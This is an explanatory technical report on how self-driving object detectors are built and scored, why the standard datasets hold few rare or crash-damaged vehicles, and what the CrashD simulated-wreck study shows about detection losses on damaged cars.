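# Failures of driving perception on unusual and crash-damaged vehicles, and what the datasets leave out

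## How a driving detector learns and is scored

A self-driving car needs a continuously updated list of the objects around it, with the position, size, heading and type of each. The software that produces this list is called an object detector. It takes camera images or laser scans and returns boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a confidence score. The detector learns what each class looks like from recordings of traffic in which people have marked the correct boxes. Those recordings mostly show ordinary, undamaged vehicles, so a low sports car, an excavator or a saloon with its front crushed in may look quite unlike anything in them.

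Detection is an early step in a longer chain. Cameras, radar and LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distance from the reflections of its own beams) feed the detector. A tracker then links the detector's boxes from one moment to the next, which gives each object a history and a speed. A prediction module estimates where each object will go, and a planner chooses the car's own path. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes detection as the source of observations for all these later steps. If a robotaxi drives into an overturned lorry, the detector may have returned no box, the tracker may have dropped the box, the prediction module may have predicted that the lorry would move, or the planner may have braked too late. Each fault needs a different remedy, but the collision looks the same from outside whichever one caused it.

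Researchers repeatedly use three public datasets. KITTI, from 2012, holds about an hour and a half of driving in Karlsruhe, Germany, all by day and in good weather. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, which has 1,150 scenes of the same length from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View.

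### From laser points to a box

*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) describes a LiDAR detector that is simple enough to follow from end to end. Suppose a saloon 5.0 m long, 1.9 m wide and 1.5 m high stands ahead of the car. The laser beams strike only the surfaces that face the scanner, so the saloon appears as a partial shell of points. The full set of points from one scan is called the point cloud. The number of points on a vehicle falls sharply with distance. In nuScenes, a labelled object has at most about 12,000 points at 3 m and at most 100 at 80 m.

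PointPillars first divides the ground into square cells, 0.16 m on a side, and groups the points above each cell into a vertical column, or pillar. For car detection the grid covers 70.4 m ahead and 40 m to either side, which makes 440 by 500 cells, about 97 percent of them empty. Each point in a pillar is described by nine numbers: its three coordinates, the strength of the reflection, its three offsets from the average of the points in the pillar, and its two horizontal offsets from the pillar's centre. A small neural network turns the contents of each pillar into 64 learned numbers, or features. These features are placed back on the grid to form something like an image seen from above, with 64 channels instead of red, green and blue. A second network, of a kind also used on photographs, then combines neighbouring cells at several scales, so that the features at one spot can represent a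 bumper, a side panel and the gap between them together.

The last stage proposes boxes. At each position on the map the detector starts from a preset box, known as an anchor, with the dimensions of a typical car: 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high, laid out at 0 and at 90 degrees. For every anchor the network outputs a confidence score and a set of corrections that shift, turn and resize the box. The correction for length is a logarithm of a ratio:

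Δl = log(true length / anchor length)

Width and height follow the same rule. For the saloon, the correct values are log(5.0/3.9), or about 0.25, for length and log(1.9/1.6), or about 0.17, for width. Several neighbouring anchors usually produce boxes for the same vehicle, so a final step keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other that overlaps it by more than a set amount.

The network begins with random weights and learns to produce the corrections and scores through training. An anchor counts as a positive example if it overlaps a labelled car well enough on the ground plane, and as background if it has little overlap. The training procedure ignores most anchors in between. Over 160 passes through the data, it adjusts the weights to reduce errors in class and box geometry. In the KITTI experiments, the training half held 3,712 scans. Lang and colleagues augmented this data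 by pasting 15 cars from other scans into each scene and by applying small shifts, turns and rescalings. The pasted cars also came from KITTI, so anything the network learned about how a partial shell of points relates to a vehicle's full length came from KITTI cars and their slightly altered copies.

Some detectors, such as the pillar-based *AFDet* (2020), do not use preset anchor boxes. They still have to learn sizes from labelled vehicles, so dropping the anchors removes one possible source of bias but not the dependence on training data.

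A camera detector has a harder time with distance because an image does not record depth. Mao and colleagues note that depth estimates from images normally have large errors. *ZFusion* (2025) describes two common ways around this. In one, the model holds a set of learned candidate objects in 3D space and projects them onto the images to gather the relevant features. In the other, it predicts depth for the image and uses it to place the image features on a map seen from above. Many camera detectors work only in two dimensions and return a rectangle around the object in the image. Cameras are cheap and capture colour and texture that a laser scan lacks, so some systems combine both sensors.

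### When a box counts as correct

A benchmark has to decide whether a predicted box and a labelled box refer to the same object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = volume that the two boxes share / volume that they cover together

Intersection over union (IoU) is the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total volume they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect fit. For 2D boxes, area replaces volume. A prediction counts as a match if its class is right and its IoU is above the benchmark's threshold.

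Suppose the detector places its box for the saloon exactly on the centre of the car, at the right angle, but doesn't correct the preset size. The predicted box has a volume of 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.5 = 9.36 cubic metres, and the true box has a volume of 5.0 × 1.9 × 1.5 = 14.25. The smaller box lies inside the larger one, so the shared volume is 9.36, the combined volume is 14.25, and the IoU is 0.66. This counts as a correct detection at a threshold of 0.5, but as two errors at 0.7, a false box and an undetected car. Applying half the needed logarithmic correction would have raised the IoU to 0.81, which passes both thresholds.

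Both thresholds are common. *3D-VField* (Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues, 2021) scores cars at 0.7 on KITTI and on CrashD, its set of simulated wrecks, but at 0.5 on Waymo Open. A detector's score at one threshold cannot be compared directly with its score at the other.

The saloon in this example has a poorly fitted box, which overlaps it by too little to count as a match in the benchmark. An object is missed when no predicted box overlaps it even at a very low threshold. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit for sorting detection errors, sets this threshold at an IoU of 0.1. It counts a box of the right class with an overlap between 0.1 and the matching threshold as a localisation error. It also counts wrong classes separately, so a well-placed box around an excavator with the label "truck" is not a miss. If a planner discards boxes below some confidence score, a low-scoring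 detection has the same effect as no detection, whatever its overlap.

The two failures have very different consequences on the road. With no box, the planner has nothing to avoid unless another part of the system detects the obstacle. The undersized box gives the planner an obstacle in the right place, but the rear bumper is 0.55 m closer than the rear of the box. That error matters at close range and much less at 60 m.

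A poorly fitted box can result from an error in the classifier rather than in the part of the network that fits boxes. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) identified five ways that two image detectors could lose an object. The detector may propose no region around it. The resizing step may pull a good proposal off target. The classifier may assign the wrong class, or score the object as background. Or the classifier may score a badly placed box above a well-placed one, so that the step that removes duplicates deletes the better box. They found that the errors TIDE counts as localisation errors came mostly from the classifier. Their evidence comes from photographs, but the same could happen in PointPillars, which also removes duplicates by score. A benchmark's error count describes the detector's output, and is weaker evidence about which part to repair.

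### Average precision and average recall

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a true object. Recall is the share of true objects that some box matches. With TP for correct boxes, FP for false ones and N for the number of true objects:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)  
recall = TP / N

Both depend on how confident a box must be before it counts. The benchmark therefore sorts all boxes from the most to the least confident and recomputes precision and recall as it moves down the list. Average precision (AP) summarises the resulting curve:

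AP = 100 × ∫₀¹ max{ p(r′) : r′ ≥ r } dr

Here p(r′) is the precision at recall r′, and the maximum smooths out dips in the curve. A score of 100 means the detector matched every object and ranked no false box above a correct one.

In a test with only two cars, suppose a detector returns a tight box around a hatchback (IoU 0.86, confidence 0.9) and a looser one around a saloon (IoU 0.66, confidence 0.8). At an IoU threshold of 0.5, both boxes match and AP is 100. At 0.7, the second box fails, recall stops at one half, and AP is 50. If the looser box had the higher confidence, AP would be 25. The detector found both cars in every case. This matters for much of the argument over unusual vehicles, because a published fall in AP at 0.7 can reflect missed cars, poorly fitting boxes or both. Separating these causes requires a count at a much lower IoU threshold.

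Average recall (AR) leaves false boxes out. In the form common for image detectors it is the mean of the recall at ten thresholds:

AR = (1/10) × Σ recall(t), for t = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95

In the two-car test, recall is 1 at the first four thresholds, one half at the next four and zero at the last two, which gives an AR of 0.60, or 60 on a scale of 100. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) chose this measure for *CODA*, a collection of odd objects from real roads, because they labelled only the difficult objects in each image. A detector that also correctly marked the ordinary cars around them would have had a low AP, because those boxes would have counted as errors. However, AR rewards quantity to some degree, since extra boxes carry no penalty unless the benchmark caps their number.

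nuScenes avoids IoU altogether. A prediction matches there if its centre lies close enough to the true centre on the ground, and the score averages over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Caesar and colleagues chose this partly to separate the finding of an object from the estimation of its size. The box that failed on the saloon at 0.7 would pass every one of these limits, and its size error would show up in a separate measure.

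None of these scores accounts for how dangerous an error is. Mao and colleagues point out that AP penalises missing an object beside the car about as much as missing one far away. Researchers have proposed alternatives that measure how much a detector's errors change the planned path, but these depend on a planner that also makes errors.

### Ways for an object to be unusual

Vehicles can be unusual in several ways, which call for different tests. Some, such as excavators, belong to a rare class. A dataset may have a label for excavators but very few examples of them. In nuScenes, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many examples as the least common, compared with 36 times as many in KITTI. In principle, recording more excavators would help.

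A wedge-shaped sports car and a crushed saloon are both cars. The detector has a label for cars and was trained on thousands of them; only the shape of these two is unusual. Li and colleagues call such objects novel instances of common classes and hold that a detector ought to recognise them. A detector that doesn't recognise them is failing at the task it was trained for.

The place and the sensor can also change while the vehicles stay ordinary. Sun and colleagues count about 34,000 points in the average nuScenes scan, 120,000 in KITTI and 177,000 in Waymo Open, so the same hatchback would look different in each. They also report a pronounced gap between the American cities in their own dataset.

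Some objects have no class, such as a loose tyre rolling down a motorway. Most detectors are closed-set, meaning they can report only the classes in their training labels. Training also usually treats everything unlabelled as background, so the network learns to give such objects low scores. An open-world detector has an additional output for "unknown object". Whether an object counts as a rare class or as unknown depends on the detector. An excavator is a rare class for a model with a label for it, but an unknown object for a PointPillars model trained to detect only cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

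Researchers call an object out-of-domain if it differs systematically from the training data, whether in shape, size, condition, place or sensor. Domain adaptation prepares a detector for such objects using some knowledge of the new data, such as the average size of the vehicles in it. Domain generalisation, as Lehner and colleagues define it, aims to improve performance on the new data without any knowledge of it. Generalisation is the more relevant test for crash damage, because a company can measure the cars in another country before expanding there but cannot measure the damage from future crashes in advance.

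## What the standard datasets contain and leave out

A benchmark gives evidence only about objects that someone recorded, labelled and chose to score. A detector may have no published result on ambulances because the cameras recorded none, because the annotators labelled them "vehicle", or because the benchmark ignores the ambulance label. The published class lists and counts usually show which reason applies.

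### Where the recordings come from

The labelled recordings are short and cover little ground. Waymo Open, the longest of the three main LiDAR datasets, has 6.4 hours, and nuScenes has 5.5. Sun and colleagues measured the total area within 75 metres of the recording cars' paths and found 5 square kilometres for nuScenes and 76 for Waymo Open.

The scenes are also selected. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues picked 1,000 scenes by hand from 15 hours of driving, looking for dense traffic, dangerous manoeuvres and rare objects such as ambulances and animals. Ambulances were still the rarest class. Because of this selection, nobody can work out from nuScenes how often a car in Boston meets an ambulance.

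Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) similarly looked for crowded scenes with under-represented objects, unusual weather and odd behaviour when they built *Argoverse 2*, a dataset of 1,000 15-second scenes from Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington. They report that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit, so an object can be rare in a dataset simply because of where the cars drove.

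Camera-only datasets are much larger, but only a small part of them is labelled. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) contains 100,000 driving videos. Caesar and colleagues count about 1,000 hours of footage from New York and San Francisco, with 100 million images. Of these images, 100,000 have labels, but none has 3D boxes.

SODA10M, which a Huawei laboratory released in 2021, is even more lopsided. It has ten million unlabelled images from 32 Chinese cities and 20,000 labelled ones, according to *PLoc* (2024), a paper on evaluation criteria. The labelled training set has 5,000 images with 41,110 boxes, and *Dual-Curriculum Teacher for Domain-Inconsistent Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes all of them as city streets by day in clear weather. *Cross-Domain Car Detection Model with Integrated Convolutional Block Attention Mechanism* (2023) shows that these images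 all come from Shanghai, while more than half of the 5,000 test images show highways and a third show night, so a detector trained only on the labelled training images has no examples of either before the test.

| Dataset | Places | Labelled material | Classes labelled / scored | Treatment of rare vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | 22 scenes, 1.5 hours | 8 / 3 | Vans and trucks fall outside the car class |
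| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 1,000 scenes, 5.5 hours | 23 / 10 | Ambulances and police vehicles have labels but no score |
| Waymo Open | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 1,150 scenes, 6.4 hours | 4 / 4 | All types share one vehicle class |
| BDD100K | New York, San Francisco | 100,000 images | 10 / 10 | No class for emergency vehicles or construction machines |
| SODA10M | 32 Chinese cities; labelled training images from Shanghai only | 20,000 images | 6 / 6 | No class for emergency vehicles or construction machines |
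| Argoverse 2 | Six American cities | 1,000 scenes, about 4 hours | 30 / 26 | Classes with fewer than 6,000 boxes have no score |

### What the scoring rules remove

KITTI's annotators gave vans, trucks and trams their own classes, but the benchmark scores only cars, pedestrians and cyclists. A detector can therefore miss every van without lowering its car score. Car detectors also learn from a narrower range of vehicle sizes, because their positive examples exclude the tallest and longest vehicles. The benchmark does not score emergency vehicles, construction machines, trailers or debris as separate classes.

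Waymo Open's annotators, by contrast, put every vehicle, from hatchbacks to articulated lorries, into one class with 6.1 million 3D boxes. Rare vehicles therefore count towards a detector's score, but very little. If one vehicle box in a thousand surrounded a fire engine or an excavator, a detector that missed all of them would lose a tenth of a percentage point of recall, a smaller difference than many changes to a network's training would make. There is a good argument for a single class, since a planner has to avoid a lorry and an excavator alike and gains little from knowing which is which. But researchers who want to test a detector on excavators must first search the vehicle boxes for them. Waymo Open's other three classes are pedestrians, cyclists and signs, so debris has no class.

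Caesar and colleagues labelled 23 classes in nuScenes and then reduced them to ten for the detection benchmark. They merged similar classes, such as rigid and bendy buses, and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Nine classes have no score as a result:

- ambulances and police vehicles
- debris and animals
- pushchairs, wheelchairs and personal mobility devices
- objects that people push or pull
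- bicycle racks

The nuScenes detection benchmark kept construction vehicles and trailers as classes. Its overall score weights all ten classes equally, so construction vehicles count for as much as cars. PointPillars reached an AP of 68.4 on cars, but only 23.4 on trailers and 4.1 on construction vehicles. Caesar and colleagues attribute the low score for construction vehicles partly to how much they vary in size and shape. Even the predicted boxes that matched a construction vehicle had an average size error of 0.49 (0 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.16 for cars.

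However, a low score in a rare class can have other causes. Bicycles scored 1.1 in the same test, but about 30 when Caesar and colleagues excluded boxes outside the mapped area.

The 10,000 in the nuScenes rule refers to boxes, and there are far fewer separate vehicles. The annotators drew boxes twice a second, so an object in view for a whole 20-second scene has about 40. Ten thousand boxes could therefore come from as few as 250 objects. The whole dataset has 1.4 million boxes, and the most common class has 10,000 times as many as the rarest, so ambulances can have at most about 140 boxes. Four ambulances, each in view for a full scene, would account for all of them. Similarly, Waymo Open's 6.1 million vehicle boxes belong to about 60,000 vehicles.

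Argoverse 2 goes furthest in keeping rare classes. Wilson and colleagues complain that nobody could evaluate the detection of pushchairs or wheelchairs with earlier datasets, and they score 26 of their 30 classes. Their cut-off of 6,000 boxes is easier to reach than its small difference from the nuScenes cut-off suggests, because they labelled ten times a second. An object in view for a whole 15-second scene has 150 boxes, so 40 objects could be enough to pass. The benchmark covers more kinds of object, but its results for the rarest may be based on few individual objects. Annotators drew boxes only within five metres of the mapped driving area, which excludes anything that has left the road and come to rest further away.

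SODA10M has six classes: car, truck, tram, pedestrian, cyclist and tricycle. An excavator fits none of them well, so annotators must either label it a truck or leave it unmarked, as part of the background. Annotators using BDD100K's ten classes face much the same choice.

Labelling range also matters, especially for stationary objects on fast roads. Waymo Open's LiDAR labels end at 75 m. A car at 120 km/h covers that distance in a little over two seconds, so the dataset's 3D scores don't measure whether a system can detect an overturned lorry in time to stop at that speed. About 14 percent of the boxes in Argoverse 2 lie beyond 75 m, compared with less than 1 percent in nuScenes and Waymo Open.

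### Damaged vehicles on the road

None of these datasets has a separate class for damaged vehicles. The nuScenes annotators would have labelled a saloon with a crushed front as a car. They also recorded attributes for each object, but these cover visibility, activity and pose, not condition. *Towards Vision Zero* (Zimmer, Greer and colleagues, 2025) points out that KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open contain no labelled accidents. The number of wrecks in the recordings is therefore unknown, but it is unlikely to be large in a few hours of city driving.

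The gap extends well beyond these three. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) surveys 78 street-scene datasets and lists damaged-vehicle detection as a task in its own right, useful for finding unroadworthy cars and hit-and-run drivers and for settling insurance claims. Huang and colleagues found no benchmark for this task with dashcam or surveillance footage, only sets of mobile phone photographs. Damage to the road surface has had much more attention, and one collection in the survey has 47,420 road images from six countries. The survey excluded work that used no cameras, so it could have missed a LiDAR-only collection, though Zimmer and colleagues do not list one either.

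Crash videos are plentiful, and many are filmed from cars. Zimmer and colleagues compare 15 earlier accident datasets. Most exist to train software to recognise an accident or predict one a few seconds ahead, which only requires labelling the clip or the moment of impact. Only two of the 15 have boxes around objects. One is a simulation, and the other, MM-AU, has 11,727 real accident videos from the driver's view and about 2.2 million 2D boxes, but no 3D ones. MM-AU is probably the closest thing to a test of camera detectors on freshly crashed cars, but someone would first have to mark which of the vehicles in its boxes are damaged.

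*CROWD* (2026) notes that selection effects shape the dashcam footage people share on the web, and that benchmarks made from it concentrate on crashes and critical events. *CROWD* itself is a collection of continuous urban dashcam driving from around the world. Such recordings could in principle show how many damaged vehicles a driver meets per hour, which neither crash clips nor hand-picked scenes can. They don't fill the gap described here, because dashcams record no LiDAR and someone would still have to find and label the damaged vehicles. As of April 2026, *CROWD* still lists Argoverse, nuScenes, Waymo Open and PandaSet as the established multi-sensor benchmarks.

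### Photographs for insurance claims

Large public datasets of damaged cars exist, but their makers intended them for insurers. *CarDD* (Wang, Li and Wu, 2022) contains 4,000 photographs from Flickr and Shutterstock, with more than 9,000 areas of damage outlined. VehiDE is larger, with 13,945 images and about 32,000 areas of damage according to *CrashSplat*, in which Chileban, Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan (2025) trained a damage-finding model on both datasets.

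The labelling rules in CarDD are based on how repairs are charged. Wang and colleagues took the rules from the claim standards of Ping An, a large Chinese insurer, and five of the company's experts worked on the annotation team. A scratch that runs across two doors counts as two areas of damage because a garage charges for each door, but several dents in one panel count as a single area because they cost the same to repair as one. Where a crack, a dent and a scratch overlap, the annotators recorded the crack, the most serious of the three.

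CarDD outlines areas of damage, but a driving detector needs labels for whole vehicles. Its photographs also come without laser scans or distances, and they were taken close to the car, whereas a driving camera would show a road with a car somewhere on it. The saloon from the earlier examples, seen from behind at 60 m through one of the front cameras in nuScenes, would cover about 36 by 29 pixels, or roughly 1,000 in total. CarDD counts an area of damage as "small" if it covers fewer than 16,384 pixels, so a "small" dent can cover about 16 times as many pixels as the entire car does in the driving image.

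CarDD also lacks labels for the most severely damaged cars, which matter most for driving perception. Wang and colleagues chose six types of damage that are frequent and easy to define: dents, scratches, cracks, broken glass, broken lamps and flat tyres. They rejected "smash" as a category because it is a mixture of the others. They attached the photographs of smashed and burned cars that they found to the dataset without labels. This suits insurers, who have little use for separate dent and scratch labels once a car is a write-off. A driving detector can recognise a car with a scratched door much more easily than one that has lost its front end, because a scratch doesn't change the car's shape.

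Wang and colleagues say that models trained on undamaged vehicles "are no longer effective" on damaged ones, and give this as a reason for making the dataset. They tested how well various networks find damage, but not whether a vehicle detector still finds the car. CrashCar101, a synthetic set that adds computer-generated damage to 3D models of cars, also has labels for car parts and types of damage.

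### Crashes filmed from above a motorway

The closest match to the missing data is Accid3nD, a dataset from the Technical University of Munich. Zimmer and colleagues recorded traffic on a stretch of the A9 motorway with cameras, radars and a LiDAR mounted on two gantry bridges. The dataset contains real high-speed crashes in which vehicles overturn or catch fire. It has 111,945 labelled frames and about 2.6 million 3D boxes, each with a matching 2D box, an object outline and an ID that stays the same across frames.

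Most of those boxes surround ordinary traffic. The average frame shows 24 objects, and Zimmer and colleagues do not report how many are damaged. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025), a shorter paper by Zimmer and members of the same group, gives a better idea of the number of wrecks. It describes a version of the dataset with ten crash sequences, 48,144 labelled frames and 93,012 3D boxes. That version has separate classes for vans, trailers and emergency vehicles. Accid3nD has only six classes, for cars, trucks, buses, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians, so rare vehicles, such as the emergency vehicles recorded at the scene, can end up in the same class as ordinary ones.

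The group's methods for choosing and labelling the recordings each have a weakness. A rule-based program picked out likely accidents from 128 days of footage, using signs such as a sudden change of speed. Its rules focus on rear-end collisions, so other kinds of crash may be under-represented. Existing detectors and a tracker then produced a first draft of each label, which people checked and adjusted. If a detector drew an ordinary car-sized box around a crushed car, the label is right only if the checker noticed and corrected it. This matters much more for the wrecks than for the passing traffic, because the detectors' size estimates for wrecks are what is in question.

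In Zimmer and colleagues' tests on the recordings, the better of two networks for 2D detection reached an average precision of 80.1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. For 3D detection from single camera images, the best combination reached only 18.2, even at a looser threshold of 0.1. Small depth errors can lower the 3D score even when the software detects the vehicles. The average labelled object is 245 m from the sensor, where a depth error of 2 percent moves a box by 4.9 m, nearly the full length of a saloon. The 3D box can then miss the vehicle altogether, even if the 2D box in the same image is accurate.

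They also measured how well the system raised the alarm, which was their main purpose because a faster alarm brings medical help sooner. The rule-based program reported 120 breakdowns, four of them false. A second program, which learned from 2,216 labelled accidents, was right in 75 percent of the cases it reported. The dataset could be used to compare results on damaged and intact vehicles, but none of the published scores separates the two, so they don't show whether a detector does worse on a wreck.

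Even with such a comparison, the result would not apply directly to sensors on a car. A gantry sensor points down at roofs and bonnets from a fixed position, against a background that hardly changes. A scanner on a car is lower and moves with the traffic. It mostly captures the rear or side of the vehicle ahead, and other vehicles often block part of its view. The laser points from a crushed bonnet would form quite different partial shapes from these two positions. The recordings also come from a single motorway, and Zimmer and colleagues say they still intend to collect data on urban crashes.

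### Why the gap persists

Crashes are rare at any one place, and nobody can safely stage realistic ones in traffic. In 128 days the Munich system counted 831,969 vehicles, with about one confirmed breakdown for every 7,000, and a broken-down vehicle may have no visible damage. A fixed sensor can record for months, but a recording car has to pass a crash site in the short time before the wreck is towed away, which is unlikely in a dataset of five or six hours. Searching existing recordings is also slow. For CODA, Li and colleagues went through about a million scenes and kept only a small fraction.

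Privacy makes driving data harder to release. Zimmer and colleagues blurred faces and number plates, as did Caesar and colleagues, who used software because labelling 1.4 million images by hand would have cost too much. Wang and colleagues obscured or deleted photographs that showed either. Blurring probably protects people less well at a crash, because the date, place and look of the wreck may be enough to match the footage to a news report. Liability may also discourage release, since footage of a collision can become evidence in a claim, which gives a company whose own car was involved a reason to withhold it. This is an inference from the incentives, and none of these papers gives it as a reason. Companies that run test fleets presumably have recordings of damaged vehicles, but outsiders cannot tell how many.

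Dataset builders also tend to label what is common. Wang and colleagues chose their six types of damage partly from an insurer's statistics on how often each occurs, and each picture took about three minutes to annotate. Caesar and colleagues cut the classes with the fewest boxes. Such a rule makes statistical sense, because an average precision calculated from three or four ambulances would depend heavily on which ones happened to drive past. Leaving ambulances out makes the ranking of detectors steadier, but the ranking would then stay the same even if the leading detector missed every ambulance in the dataset.

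## A controlled test with simulated crashes: the CrashD dataset

Simulation is one way around the shortage of recorded crashes. In 2022, Lehner and colleagues released CrashD, a collection of laser scans of simulated wrecks, together with their 3D-VField training method. The claim that LiDAR detectors fail on damaged cars comes largely from this dataset. In the paper's main result, the average precision (AP) of PointPillars fell from 65.2 on ordinary intact cars to 22.5 on damaged old and sports cars. Yet a table of counts in the same paper shows that PointPillars put a box on more than 99 percent of those damaged cars. The two figures are compatible because the AP requires a close fit (an IoU of 0.7), while the count requires only a slight overlap (0.1).

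### Building the wrecks

Lehner and colleagues made the crashes in BeamNG's driving simulator, whose physics engine deforms a car's body on impact. For each batch, their program picked five cars and another vehicle to hit them one after another. The simulator repaired the hitting vehicle before each new run. Some batches had frontal or rear impacts and others had side impacts, with the exact angle and side chosen at random.

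Each impact was light, moderate or hard, depending on how far away the hitting vehicle started. A longer run-up meant a higher speed, but Lehner and colleagues give no speeds, so nobody can match a "hard" crash in CrashD to a standard crash test. Two groups of cars, two types of impact and three intensities made 12 combinations. The program ran at least 64 batches of each, for a total of at least 3,840 separate accidents.

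The cars fall into two groups, "normal" and "rare". The 12 normal models are fictional but resemble most cars on German and American roads. The seven rare models are mostly old cars from Europe, the United States and Asia, and include some muscle cars, a very small car and a wedge-shaped sports car. Vans, trucks, pickups and buses appear only as vehicles that hit the cars, because KITTI's car class excludes them.

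The program then placed the wrecks in an empty car park, 10 to 40 m from a simulated 64-beam LiDAR modeled on KITTI's. It never put two cars in the same direction from the LiDAR, so no car hid another. It scanned each batch ten times, moving the cars to new random positions each time.

Lehner and colleagues kept a crashed car in a scan only if its damage faced the scanner to within 35 degrees. They could not turn the damage towards the scanner instead, because the BeamNG simulator automatically repairs any car that a program rotates. The scans therefore show cars with side damage from the side, and cars with frontal or rear damage from the front, the rear or a three-quarter angle. A real driver may well approach a crashed car from its undamaged side, so CrashD probably overstates the effect of damage on detection in an average approach.

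The dataset has 15,340 scenes, each with one to five cars. Half of the 46,936 cars are damaged. These 23,468 damaged cars are repeated views of a smaller number of wrecks, about six views per wreck if the program made the minimum number of accidents.

### The repaired car as a control

After scanning the wrecks, the program repaired each car and scanned it again in the same place. Every damaged car in CrashD therefore has an intact counterpart of the same model, scanned by the same sensor at the same distance. Both scenes have the same identifier in the data files, according to CrashD's *Data Format Description*.

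The intact twins matter because these detectors do worse on simulated cars than on real ones even without damage. PointPillars scored 88.2 on KITTI's "easy" cars, which are large in the image and fully visible, but only 65.2 on CrashD's normal intact cars, which are also fully visible. This 23-point gap has nothing to do with crashes and could come from the fictional car models, the simulated laser or the unfamiliar car park. Comparing wrecks with their repaired twins excludes most of these causes, which would be mistaken for effects of damage if the wrecks were compared with KITTI cars.

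The control isn't perfect, because crash scenes can contain parts that came off the cars, such as a loose tyre, and the repaired scenes do not. Rarity has no equivalent control. The rare cars are different models in different positions, and there are only seven of them, so one or two very odd designs could account for much of the gap between rare and normal cars.

### The scores of three detectors

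Lehner and colleagues tested three LiDAR detectors: PointPillars, SECOND and Part-A². PointPillars divides the space around the car into columns, while SECOND, from 2018, divides it into small 3D cells. Part-A², from 2020, also estimates where on a car each laser point lies, for example near a wheel or near the roof. The team trained all three on KITTI and applied them to CrashD without further adjustment. A follow-up, *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues, 2023), repeats the CrashD scores for PointPillars and Part-A². It notes that the detectors did not use the strength of the laser reflections, so errors in simulating that strength could not have affected the results.

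| AP at IoU 0.7 | Normal, intact | Normal, damaged | Rare, intact | Rare, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 65.2 | 43.7 | 34.1 | 22.5 |
| SECOND | 72.7 | 56.7 | 41.9 | 32.8 |
| Part-A² | 83.1 | 63.3 | 74.0 | 52.3 |

Damage lowered every detector's score, by 16 to 22 points for normal cars and 9 to 22 points for rare cars. Every detector already scored lower on undamaged rare cars than on undamaged normal cars.

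The choice of detector made at least as much difference. The three detectors had scored between 77.1 and 79.2 on KITTI's moderately difficult cars, but on rare damaged cars their scores were 30 points apart. Part-A² did better on rare damaged cars than PointPillars did on normal damaged cars. Someone choosing between the three by their KITTI scores would have had almost no reason to prefer Part-A².

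KITTI's image benchmark also requires an overlap (IoU) of 70 percent for cars, according to its rules page, cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*. The same threshold is stricter in three dimensions than in two. A box that is 12 percent too small in every direction has an overlap of 77 percent in an image, which passes, and 68 percent in a laser scan, which fails.

### Why rarity can cost more than damage

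PointPillars lost 22 points on normal cars damaged in an accident and 31 points on undamaged rare cars. SECOND lost 16 and 31 points, respectively. Lehner and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the car is unusual. An accident typically deforms only one region, while an unusual design changes the whole set of laser points.

The arithmetic of IoU also suggests that unusual size matters more than a dent. Suppose a wedge-shaped sports car is 1.1 m high and the detector gives it a more typical height of 1.5 m. Even if the length, width, position and heading are exactly right, the IoU is 1.1/1.5, or 0.73, and almost any further error takes it below 0.7. A dented door on an ordinary saloon doesn't change the car's length or height, so it lowers the IoU much less. Lehner and colleagues also found that correcting for average vehicle size recovered much of the loss on rare cars, which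 suggests that size was a large part of the problem.

Part-A² does not fit the pattern, because it lost 20 points on damaged normal cars and only 9 on intact rare ones. Lehner and colleagues suggest that it does well on unfamiliar cars because it concentrates on parts such as wheels and how they relate to each other. Old cars and sports cars have wheels in much the usual arrangement, whereas a crash can displace a wheel or bend the bodywork around it. That would explain the reversal, but nobody has tested it. Rarity lowered scores more than damage did for only two detectors, which have similar designs, so the results don't show that rare cars are generally harder to detect than damaged ones.

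### Type and strength of impact

The paper also gives the AP for each combination of impact and intensity. The scores for intact cars vary between these subsets, so the losses are easiest to compare as percentages of the score on the same cars after repair.

| Share of AP lost to damage (light / moderate / hard) | PointPillars | SECOND | Part-A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cars, front or rear | 22 / 48 / 53% | 10 / 32 / 37% | 9 / 29 / 37% |
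| Normal cars, side | 12 / 26 / 40% | 5 / 19 / 29% | 8 / 27 / 34% |
| Rare cars, front or rear | 20 / 32 / 44% | 8 / 14 / 23% | 14 / 24 / 34% |
| Rare cars, side | 17 / 34 / 59% | 8 / 26 / 48% | 14 / 33 / 57% |

The loss grows with crash intensity in every row and for every detector. This is good evidence that the deformation itself lowers the score, since loose parts and other side effects of the simulation would produce the same pattern only if they grew with the deformation. Light crashes lower the scores of SECOND and Part-A² by 5 to 14 percent, which is small compared with the differences between detectors.

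For normal cars, frontal and rear impacts consistently lowered detection scores more than side impacts did. The position of the scanner probably contributes. It scans the cars in the front-and-rear subsets mostly end-on, so the crushed bumper may be almost the only surface it measures, and it records few points along the side from which to estimate the length. End-on views were harder for PointPillars even without damage, with scores on intact normal cars of 60 to 64 in the front-and-rear subsets and 66 to 74 in the side subsets. Comparing only the damaged cars across the two types of impact would therefore have attributed part of the effect of viewpoint to the crash.

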